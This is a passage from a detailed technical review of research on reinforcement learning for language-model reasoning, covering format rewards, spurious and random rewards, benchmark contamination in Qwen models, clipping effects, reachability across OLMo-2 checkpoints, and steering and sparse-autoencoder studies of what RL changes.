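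| Mathstral-7B, a Mistral model | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% | 44% |

Rewarding format alone was much less effective for the Llama and Mistral models, so the Qwen results don't generalise well. Small differences in the table also mean little, because one of the three tests has only 30 problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two extra correct answers on that test account for more than half of the lead that the format and length reward has over the correctness reward.

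Xin and colleagues conclude that RL mainly activates abilities from pretraining. That is plausible for these models, because the rewards contained no information about which answers were right. But a format reward can improve the answers themselves as well as their layout, because GRPO reinforces every token in a rewarded rollout, and rollouts with a tidy ending may also contain better working.

### Learning to reach an answer

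In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that RL on a single problem can work about as well as RL on more than a thousand. To test whether the model was just learning a format, they also ran a control experiment in which they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a reward for any answer that the verifier could read, right or wrong.

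| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Format reward, 1,209 problems | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| Correctness reward, 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |
| Format reward, one problem | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Correctness reward, one problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |

With the larger set, format alone produced 77% of the usual gain on MATH-500 and 61% of the average gain. Another check by Wang and colleagues weakens what looks like strong support for the format account. They had another language model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, in a box or not. By this measure the untrained model scored 35.8%, almost the same as with the ordinary extractor. After one-problem training with the correctness reward, the two methods gave 74.6% and 74.0%, so the format gain by Lyu's definition was about zero.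 For most of the problems the model got right after training, its earlier responses had not contained the correct answer at all.

One reason is that the untrained model often failed to finish. On MATH-500, about 40% of its responses ended in repeated text, compared with about 20% for the 7B version and 2% for a Llama model. A model that learns to stop and give an answer scores higher under any extractor, even if it has learned no mathematics. Lyu found something similar with a third prompt, where the format share on MMLU was only 31%. Under that prompt, the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, compared with 24% for the RL model. Their readable answers were almost equally accurate, at 55.8% for the base model and 56.7% for the RL model.

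"Format" can therefore mean moving an answer to where the extractor reads it, which re-marking can detect, or reaching a clear answer at all, which counts as a real improvement under re-marking. The second helps anyone using the model, but it is poor evidence of better reasoning.

### Were the base models scored too low?

If researchers test the base model with an unsuitable prompt or too small a token limit, they understate its score and overstate the gain from RL. In an essay of May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base-model scores in seven widely shared RL papers with official figures and standardised tests. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the base models, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the base model once the base model was tested better. They suggested several causes, including answer format, parsing, sampling temperature, token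 limits and a lack of worked examples in the prompt.

*Spurious Rewards* was among the seven. According to Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, it gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, while the critique gives 64.3%. A gain of 29.1 points from the paper's starting score brings the model to 78.5%. The gain would be only about 14 points if measured from the critique's starting score.

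That subtraction is not quite fair, because a better set-up might also raise the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues mostly compared numbers from different evaluations rather than rerunning both models under the same conditions. Their evidence shows that the size of many reported gains is uncertain, not that the gains are false. They asked researchers to release their models and individual outputs, so that both models could be scored the same way.

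Other experiments confirm that the starting scores are unstable. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reported that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4%, with no training. Wang and colleagues raised the same model's score from 51.0% to 75.4% by putting one problem and the model's own solution in the prompt. RL on that problem reached 79.2%, so most of RL's gain was available without changing the weights. For the 1.5B model, the example raised the score only to 59.0%, while RL reached 72.8%. The choice of example also mattered, since four official examples raised the 7B model only to 59.2%.

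### What format leaves unexplained

Answer format is a good explanation for large gains in the first few dozen training steps, especially when a small model starts with a poor score and the extractor looks for the answer in only one place. It also explains why researchers can report different gains for identical outputs. For the four SimpleRL pairs, it accounts for most of the apparent transfer of learning from mathematics to other subjects.

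Answer format doesn't account for the difference between rewarding correctness and rewarding format. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with 1,209 problems, rewarding correctness beat rewarding format by 8.6 points on MATH-500 and by nearly 15 on Minerva Math, a set of university science problems. In their one-problem run, accuracy also rose from 69.8% to 74.0% after the model was already using boxes in 97% of its answers. The 32B model kept almost all of its reported gain when its answers were re-marked, and Misra and colleagues found large gains from RL after the model had already learned the layout through fine-tuning. Something besides format improved in these cases. The model could be reasoning better, but it could also be making fewer slips, choosing more reliably among methods it could already use, or finishing more often.

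## Why can random or wrong rewards raise scores?

RL with a reward unrelated to the answers raises some models' scores a lot, which it should not do if RL works by showing a model which answers are right. Researchers have attributed the gains to a quirk of GRPO, to test questions in the pretraining data and to the strength of the starting model. The latest experiments suggest that none of these explanations is enough by itself.

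### The spurious-rewards experiment

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times, with a different reward each time. In the most extreme version, a coin flip decided whether each rollout got a reward of 1 or 0. To reward mistakes in another version, they found the model's most common answer to each training question, kept only the questions where that answer was wrong, and rewarded rollouts that repeated it.

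| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |

Rewarding rollouts by coin flip raised scores more than the format-only reward, which added 13.8 points. Rewarding 0.1%, 30% or 70% of rollouts at random, instead of half, gave similar gains at different speeds. Rewarding none changed nothing, because every advantage was then zero.

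Spurious rewards helped other model families little or not at all. OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat under them and improved substantially only when the reward depended on correct answers. Llama models gained little or got worse. Even for Qwen, the effect was much weaker on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. On that test, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

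The one-problem result is similarly puzzling, since a single problem can hardly teach a model much mathematics. When Shao and colleagues tried Wang and colleagues' one-problem method on other model families, it often produced no gain.

A coin flip contains no information about how to solve an equation, so the improvement must come from something the model already had. Shao and colleagues concluded that RLVR, at least at the scale of open-source projects, triggers abilities from pretraining rather than teaching new ones. That is a reasonable explanation of the coin-flip gain, but the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards may have a different source. Unlike the coin flip, the reward for wrong answers partly works as a format reward, because a rollout can match a wrong label only if it reaches a readable answer.

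### Clipping and the habit of writing code

With coin-flip rewards, each rollout is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates to any token's probability should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues proposed that GRPO's clipping limit, often a 20% change in a token's probability, keeps these updates from canceling out.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a numerical example. If a token starts with a probability of 0.5, clipping cancels further upward pushes once the probability rises above 0.6, and further downward pushes once it falls below 0.4. Pushes in the opposite direction still go through. The two effects roughly balance. If a token starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only cancel downward pushes, once the probability falls below 0.68. The same is true of every token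 that starts above about 0.83 (1 divided by 1.2), where only the lower limit can apply. Over many updates, this should make the model even more likely to produce the tokens it already gives a high probability.

One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is code reasoning, in which the model writes Python as part of its working but can't run it. Shao and colleagues found code in about 65% of its MATH-500 answers before RL and over 90% after training with spurious rewards. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Prompts and rewards that directly encouraged code also raised the score.

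These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from using code more often. At 65% code, overall accuracy would be 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%, which matches the model's starting score. It would be 57.6% at 90% code and 60.9% at 100%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, more code would therefore have added about 8 to 12 points, at most a little over half of the 21.4-point gain. The true contribution could be smaller, because the model may use code more often on questions that suit it.

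Clipping also appears to be unnecessary for these gains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the bias from clipping is too small to explain them. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report runs in which no token ever left the clipping range. Five of the 15 random-reward runs with groups of four rollouts still gained more than 10 points.

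Random updates can change a model's average performance even when they average to zero. Suppose an update is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds of a correct answer by 1. A 12% chance of success becomes either 27% or 5%, which averages 16%. An 88% chance becomes either 95% or 73%, which averages 84%. Mao and colleagues derive the general form of this effect, which depends on the size of the random steps and the curvature of the measured quantity. Because the effect can raise or lower performance, it explains why random training can change scores but not why a particular model improves.

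### Had the models seen the test?

Wu and colleagues attribute the higher scores to contamination. To test for it, they gave models only the first part of each MATH-500 question and checked whether the models could complete it. One question asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The prompt stopped before mentioning 2²⁴, but Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and answered it correctly.

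| Given the first 60% of each question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: reproduced the remaining text exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gave the correct answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench (2025): reproduced the remaining text exactly | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (2025): gave the correct answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also completed the wording of 20% of the AIME 2024 questions exactly, but none from AIME 2025. This is very strong evidence that Qwen's training data included many of the older questions. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the gains, because a model can still solve a question by reasoning when that question was in its training data.

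To test the cause, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and randomly chosen numbers. They trained on 700 problems at a time and tested on 300 others. The answers are often long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so the "correct" reward gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

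An answer that misses 8,586 by 0.5 therefore earns about 0.75. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding inaccurate answers quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that spurious rewards help Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

The contrast suggests that contamination contributed to the MATH-500 gains, but RandomCalculation's problems are different in kind as well as new. They are long decimal calculations that leave little room for choosing a better method. A habit that helps with competition problems may be useless there, so random rewards could fail to raise RandomCalculation scores even if contamination played no part in the MATH-500 gains.

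Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much better before RL when they removed the chat template, the standard text wrapped around a question. The RL-trained versions mostly just reached that higher score. This agrees with Chandak and colleagues' criticism that many papers had scored their base models too low, and it means that part of the 21.4 points came from making up for an unsuitable prompt.

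### A shortcut to stored answers

Contamination alone doesn't explain why a model with the answers already in its weights got so many wrong before training. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that spurious rewards activate a shortcut to those answers. They tracked perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity fell on MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text. In Llama and OLMo models, it rose on both.

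Yan and colleagues then looked for the shortcut inside the network. They took questions that the model had got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and restored parts of layers 18 to 20 to their original weights. Accuracy on these MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on questions whose results had not changed after RL barely changed. In a second test, they weakened certain neurons in layer 19 only when a detector flagged a question as probably memorised. The detector flagged 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions and none of the questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. With this intervention, the model lost 19 of its 128 correct answers on MATH-500.

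The experiment shows that some of the gain depends on a mechanism specific to contaminated tests, but not that most of it does, since 109 of the 128 answers survived. The method also treats every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, although a model that had learned to solve a problem would produce the same pattern. Yan and colleagues count Minerva Math as contaminated, yet in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed fewer than 1% of the benchmark's questions when given the first 60% of each. On LiveMathBench, the small gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues think these gains may reflect better formatting or existing abilities rather than memory.

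### Do stronger models just suffer less?

Chen and colleagues propose that the effect depends on how often the starting model is right. If six of eight rollouts are correct, rewards assigned by a fair coin flip will go to one wrong rollout on average. If only two are correct, they will go to three. Random rewards therefore reinforce fewer mistakes in a stronger model. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, that Chen and colleagues also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, which counts against an explanation that applies only to Qwen.

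The argument explains why random rewards should harm a strong model less, but it explains less well why they should improve the model. It also predicts that two models will respond similarly if they train on the same rollouts with the same rewards. Mao and colleagues tested this prediction directly.

### The same rollouts, two different learners

Mao and colleagues used two checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-2-7B. One was from the end of pretraining, and the other was from 5 billion tokens later, early in mid-training, when the data included more mathematics. The researchers generated arithmetic word problems from templates, had each checkpoint answer them, and assigned rewards to the answers by coin flip. They then trained each checkpoint separately on each set of answers, so both checkpoints received the same text and rewards. Each of the four combinations had 16 runs of 500 updates.

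| Rollouts written by | Model trained | Accuracy before | Mean after | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% |

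The mid-training checkpoint could reach 80% when trained on answers written by a model that was scoring 2.5%. Both learners were trained with the same accidental rewards for wrong answers, so the number of those rewards can't explain the difference between them.

The 80% run was an outlier, though. The next best run with the same rollouts reached 44.0%, and the median was 11.5%, below the starting score. Without the best run, the average gain would have been 0.4 points. Of six tests Mao and colleagues planned in advance, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the mid-training checkpoint changed more when both checkpoints learned from the pretraining checkpoint's answers, not that it improved more.

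Answer extraction complicates the result further. The pretraining checkpoint often answered a question and then invented another, and the extractor could pick up a number from the second. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of a new question, the pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% and the mid-training checkpoint at 14.5%, reversing their order. The mid-training checkpoint still improved, to 38 or 39% on average, while the pretraining checkpoint got worse. This strengthens the case that the two learn differently from the same material. But the apparently self-improving mid-training checkpoint only approached the pretraining checkpoint's starting score.

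### Training on nonsense questions

Mao and colleagues then replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In a second version, they made the whole prompt random. They took a checkpoint from the end of mid-training, trained it 32 times on each version with coin-flip rewards, then tested it on real problems.

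| Training prompt | Accuracy before | Mean after | Best run | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 20.5% | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 20.5% | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Random tokens only | 20.5% | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

With the instruction, the model sometimes improved greatly without seeing any real questions or meaningful rewards, but on average it got worse. The only claim with firm statistical support is that the instruction made the model's scores change more, in either direction. Half of the runs with the instruction moved by more than 10 points, compared with none of the runs without it. The two kinds of prompt also used slightly different pools of random tokens, so the instruction may not be the only cause.

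Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly. With the instruction and random tokens, its best run reached 91.5% and its mean rose from 44.3% to 50.8%. The test problems were newly generated, so memorised answers can't easily explain these results. Familiarity with this type of problem could still explain them, and OLMo-2's mid-training data contained many similar problems.

### Reachability and three stages of training

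Mao and colleagues use these results to propose a new measurement called reachability, the highest average score that any permitted training procedure can attain from a given starting model within a fixed budget. The definition must specify which procedures, information and budget are allowed. Reachability differs from accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce, because it covers what the model could do after more training.

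Training with random rewards shows at least how much a model's score can improve without correct answers. If two training runs differed only in their answer keys, with the same coin flips for rewards and the same random token choices, they would be identical at every step because training never uses the key. Any improvement must therefore come from the model, the prompts and chance.

Current accuracy can be a poor guide to reachability. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints from different points in pretraining both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems. After the same RL with correct rewards, one averaged 5.3% over four runs and the other 31.1%. Across 37 checkpoints, Mao and colleagues describe three stages:

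- **Dormant:** neither correct nor random rewards help much.
- **Receptive:** correct rewards help a lot, but random ones do not.
- **Autodidactic**, or self-taught: random rewards can also produce large gains.

| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Stage | Before RL | Correct rewards, mean | Random rewards, mean | Random rewards, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | Dormant | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
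| End of pretraining | Receptive | 2.5% | 82.0% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | Autodidactic | 13.5% | 99.4% | 40.3% | 77.5% |

The change from dormant to receptive is clear and large, but its timing depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy to about 97% on questions about invented facts given in the prompt but had almost no effect on arithmetic.

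The evidence for the autodidactic stage is much weaker. The checkpoint in the last row had the largest average gain of the 12 from mid-training. Across all 96 random-reward runs from those checkpoints, average accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 22.2%, and at four checkpoints it fell. Accuracy reached 50% or above at some test in 35 runs, but only 15 finished at that level, so further random updates often erased the gain. The evidence from OLMo-3-7B is stronger, since average accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.7% late in mid-training, though this comes from eight runs.

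Much of the disagreement over whether random rewards work stems from whether researchers report the best run or the mean. A high best score shows that better-performing weights were close to the model's starting weights, but not that random training reliably finds them. Choosing the best run also requires the correct answers that the method was supposed to do without. Mao and colleagues define reachability as an average, so their most striking single runs don't measure it.

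### What remains disputed

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains an open question, partly because the competing studies use different models, prompts and clipping settings. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Contamination is a good explanation for part of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500, but it doesn't explain gains on newly generated problems. Clipping may strengthen a model's existing tendencies, but models can improve without it.

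It's also unclear what the successful random runs learned, though it was not the required format. All 15 OLMo-2 runs that finished at 50% or above fell below 50% under a strict extractor, and 11 scored zero, because the models had stopped using the requested answer line. Mao and colleagues suggest that the models may have begun to combine existing knowledge and skills, or may only have found a more reliable way of producing answers. Measuring pass@k before and after random training would help to separate these possibilities, but the researchers leave that to future work.

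The content of the reward mattered greatly in the OLMo-2 experiments, although spurious rewards are sometimes taken to show that it hardly matters. Correct rewards brought the checkpoint from the end of pretraining to 82.0% accuracy on average, while random rewards brought it to 6.8%. Even if 41.5% is a fairer estimate of its starting accuracy, correct rewards roughly doubled that figure and random rewards produced no such gain.

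## Does RL teach reasoning steps, or when to use them?

A model that reasons better after RL may have learned a new step, such as checking a result, or it may have started using a familiar step at better moments. Either change would raise its score, whichever answer extractor is used. To distinguish them, researchers have counted such steps in models' answers, corrupted training examples, or intervened inside the network as it generates text. Most results suggest that models learn to use existing steps better, but the evidence is strongest for small models and easy problems.

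### Four habits and two models

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why the same RL helps some models much more than others. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little mathematical knowledge but a lot of searching, because most combinations fail. Both models had similarly low scores at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

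The researchers then used another language model to find four behaviours in the answers. In the puzzle above, they might look like this:

- **Verification:** working out 8 × 4 and confirming that it equals 32.
- **Backtracking:** giving up on 30 + 25 because the total is already too large.
- **Subgoal setting:** deciding to make 8 first.
- **Backward chaining:** starting from the target and noticing that 32 divided by 4 is 8.

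Before RL, Qwen used all four behaviors more often than Llama did, and more often than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen's scores began to climb around step 30, when its answers grew longer and it verified and backtracked more. Llama did little of either throughout training. Later, Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one combination after another until one worked. A model can therefore keep checking its work without writing that it is doing so.

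### Good habits with wrong answers

To test whether these habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama before RL by fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen behaviours. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved during RL about as much as Qwen had. Two control sets had either an empty reasoning section or one filled with placeholder tokens to match the length of the real examples. Llama reached only about 30 to 35% after RL when primed with these sets, so longer answers alone were not enough to produce the improvement.

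Llama did equally well after priming with another set of examples, which showed the right behaviours but contained only wrong solutions. The RL that followed still rewarded correct answers, so the model could learn from its own attempts which combinations worked. The examples apparently only had to teach it the habit of trying something, checking it and moving on.

When the examples displayed all four habits, RL increased verification and backtracking but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. This may be because trying many combinations is the easier way to win at Countdown.

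Gandhi and colleagues also changed Llama's pretraining data. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether the text displayed the four behaviours, then had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite both groups as questions with reasoning and answers. They trained separate versions of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from each group. After RL, the version trained on text with the behaviours matched Qwen, while the version trained on text without them improved little. Because the same model rewrote both groups, exposure to Qwen's style can't explain the difference.

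These experiments are good evidence that RL depends on the habits a model starts with, since Llama learned its new habits from Claude's examples or from selected text. They don't show that RL could never have produced those habits. The runs were short, with four attempts per puzzle, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found in their own text puzzles that a rare behaviour could become established with several times as much training.

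### Damaging the content or the order

The experiment with wrong solutions suggests that the organisation of an example matters more than its accuracy. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in detail in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, but with SFT, not RL.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with wrong solutions or with damaged copies of the correct ones. In some copies they changed the content of the steps, and in others they changed which steps appeared and in what order.

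| Training examples | Average score on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| 67% of steps swapped for steps from other solutions | 52.0% |

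Models trained on shuffled steps still wrote long answers full of words associated with careful thought. Over 92% of their answers began with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Such words are therefore not reliable evidence of reasoning.

The preprint's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", overstates the result. Training on correct solutions raised the average by 9.6 points. Using solutions with wrong answers reduced that gain by a third, randomly replacing 70% of the digits reduced it by nearly half, and replacing all the digits ruined the model's performance. Shuffling the steps also damages content, because a step makes no sense if it relies on a result that comes later. In the published version, Li and colleagues dropped the subtitle and wrote more cautiously that examples with incorrect content still lead to significant gains.

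The starting model already scored 84.8% on MATH-500, so it could do the arithmetic without learning it from the examples. A weaker model might depend much more on accurate examples.

### Can RL repair bad reasoning?

Misra and colleagues added the missing RL stage. They examined 601 wrong solutions from a small model and identified six common errors, such as choosing the wrong operation or leaving out a step. They then used a program to insert these errors into GSM8K solutions and carry each one through the later calculations. They varied the type of error, its position and the share of corrupted examples to produce 360 training sets to compare with the original.

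With SFT alone, models averaged 43.6% accuracy when trained on clean data and 13.8% when every training example was corrupted. After GRPO, none of the 360 models scored more than 1.8 points below the one that had started from clean data. Accuracy before RL had almost no correlation with accuracy afterwards.

RL may have achieved this impressive recovery without rebuilding the reasoning from nothing. The most harmful examples had correct working followed by a wrong final answer, so a model trained on them may only have had to relearn to give the result of its working as its answer. Where the examples contained other errors, the model had probably learned to solve such problems in pretraining, and brief SFT may have suppressed that ability without removing it. GRPO also needs some successful rollouts to learn from, so the corrupted models were presumably still getting some answers right.

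The results with more attempts also suggest that the model already had the ability. With one attempt per problem, models given SFT on a few three-line sums before GRPO scored up to 39 points higher than the model trained with GRPO alone. With 32 attempts, the GRPO-only model solved 80.1% of the problems, and the others were less than 10 points ahead. The SFT examples therefore seem to have helped the models solve problems more reliably, partly by teaching the answer layout that the strict extractor required.

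Those sums contained no verification or backtracking, yet examples with empty reasoning did not help Llama in Countdown. The results probably differ because a typical GSM8K problem needs a short sequence of calculations, whereas Countdown needs a search through many failed attempts. The habits a model needs before RL therefore seem to depend on the task.

### How researchers look inside the network

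A model's written answers can leave out some of its reasoning, as Qwen's silent checking in Countdown shows. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, and its main activations have 1,536 numbers per token in each layer. Activations depend on the text, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

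Steering changes the activations while the model is writing:

new activations = old activations + strength × vector

The vector is another list of numbers of the same length. If adding a vector makes a base model check its work, the model must already have had that ability, because adding the vector doesn't change its weights.

Individual numbers in the activations seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that tries to rebuild the activations from a few recurring patterns, called features:

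activations ≈ s₁ × v₁ + s₂ × v₂ + …

Each v is the vector for one feature, and each s is the strength of that feature at the current token. "Sparse" means that only a few strengths are above zero at any token. Training makes the SAE's rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. To name a feature, researchers look for text where it is strong. If it is strong at the start of each new calculation, they might call it "starting a calculation". Such names are interpretations, so researchers also strengthen or remove the feature to see what happens.

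### A base model with borrowed timing

Venhoff and colleagues used these tools to build a hybrid of a base model and its trained version. They constructed it in three stages.

1. They collected sentences from the trained model's answers and trained an SAE with only 5 to 15 features on the average activations in each sentence. Another language model named the features, with titles such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations".
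2. They ran the base model over the trained model's answers and found the tokens that the base model would not have chosen. For each feature, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to choose the trained model's token.
3. In the hybrid, both models read the text written so far. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the SAE picks the strongest feature in the trained model's activations, the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, and the base model chooses the token.

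One test problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model Qwen2.5-32B got it wrong. The steered version first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 and reached the correct answer, 17.

The main measure is the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

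On GSM8K, for instance, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the RL-trained model 97.2%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gain from RL. The RL models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that trains base models directly with RL. The last column below shows results on 1,000 competition problems from the same collection as MATH-500.

| Trained model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Further competition problems |
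|---|---|---|---|
| RL, 0.5B | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| RL, 1.5B | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| RL, 7B | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| RL, 32B | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | −3% | 6% | −9% |
| Distilled, 8B | −3% | 1% | −6% |
| Distilled, 14B | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B (SFT, then RL) | 29% | 14% | 16% |

A negative figure means steering made the base model worse, and 107% means the hybrid slightly outperformed the trained model. The four RL models average 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for SFT, but that figure includes QwQ-32B. The four purely distilled models average about 8.5%.

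The fairest comparison is between the two 32B models, which share a base model and have similar gaps of 30 to 32 points on the further competition problems. Steering gained 14.9 points with the RL model's guidance and 4.0 with the distilled model's. Venhoff and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that distillation teaches new steps, but acknowledge that their vectors may not capture what distillation changes.

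Control experiments on the 1.5B and 32B RL models suggest that timing matters. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing a feature at random reduced this to 20–28%. Steering at random positions reduced it to 28% for the 32B model and made the 1.5B model worse than its base model. Random vectors made both models worse than their base models.

### How much does the hybrid prove?

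The average of 76% depends heavily on the two smallest models. RL improved the 0.5B model by only 9 points on MATH-500, so steering had to add fewer than 9 points to recover 95% of that gap. For the 7B and 32B models, steering left 40 to 51% of the gap unclosed on the harder problems. RL may have taught these models something that a few vectors can't reproduce, or better vectors might close more of the gap.

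Venhoff and colleagues also used different prompts, asking the trained models to reason step by step but giving the base model and the hybrid only the question. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct, so a missing answer box is unlikely to explain the gap. But a better prompt might have raised the base model's score without steering, as it did for several base models discussed earlier.

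A deeper problem is that timing is hard to separate from skill. The trained model reads everything the hybrid writes, and steering happens only where the trained model would have continued differently. If the base model is about to make a mistake that the trained model would avoid, their disagreement shows where the base model needs help. Venhoff and colleagues point out that steering affected only about 5 to 12% of tokens in the RL pairs, which is too little to dictate the answers. But well-timed steering can help without supplying the correction. The experiment is strong evidence that base models can carry out many of the steps, but choosing when to use them may take mathematical skill that RL has improved.

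### What changes inside the model during RL?

The hybrid shows what a base model can do with help, but not what RL changed. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues tracked features over 600 steps of GRPO. They trained one SAE on activations from all the checkpoints, because the features of separately trained SAEs would not have matched. They then measured how each feature's average strength changed. Their main starting model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training.

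Roughly ten features accounted for much of the change. The largest change in layer 27, close to the output, was more than four times the largest in layer 6. RL strengthened features that respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the edges of mathematical notation and the start of new steps. It weakened features for units, things named in the problem and connecting phrases. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

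Du and colleagues describe the features that RL strengthens mainly as formatting. That description fits the features that mark where mathematical notation begins and ends, but starting new steps and writing out operations are also part of reasoning structure. A model that puts each calculation on its own line may be less likely to skip one.

To see what the features do, the researchers added the feature vectors to the starting model's activations. They marked the answers once strictly, requiring the tags or box used in training, and once leniently.

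| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required tags or box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with the best steering strength | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, steering recovered "around 80%" of RL's performance gain, but these scores don't give that figure. Under strict marking, steering gained 14.2 points and RL gained 12.5, so steering recovered 114% of RL's gain. Under lenient marking, steering gained 5.8 points and RL gained 3.3. The confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 problems, so the lenient gains are only seven and four extra correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. Steering clearly reproduced the change in layout, but the 80% should not be read as a share of improved reasoning, because this short training hardly improved reasoning.

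### A modest gain from longer training

The model's progress had levelled off because the training program was shrinking each update. When Du and colleagues continued for 2,000 steps with updates of constant size, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the share of answers in the required layout rose from 10.8% to 98.3%. The starting figures appear to describe the model before any RL, since the short training had already taught it to use the layout about half the time. If so, the 10.8-point gain in lenient accuracy covers both periods of training.

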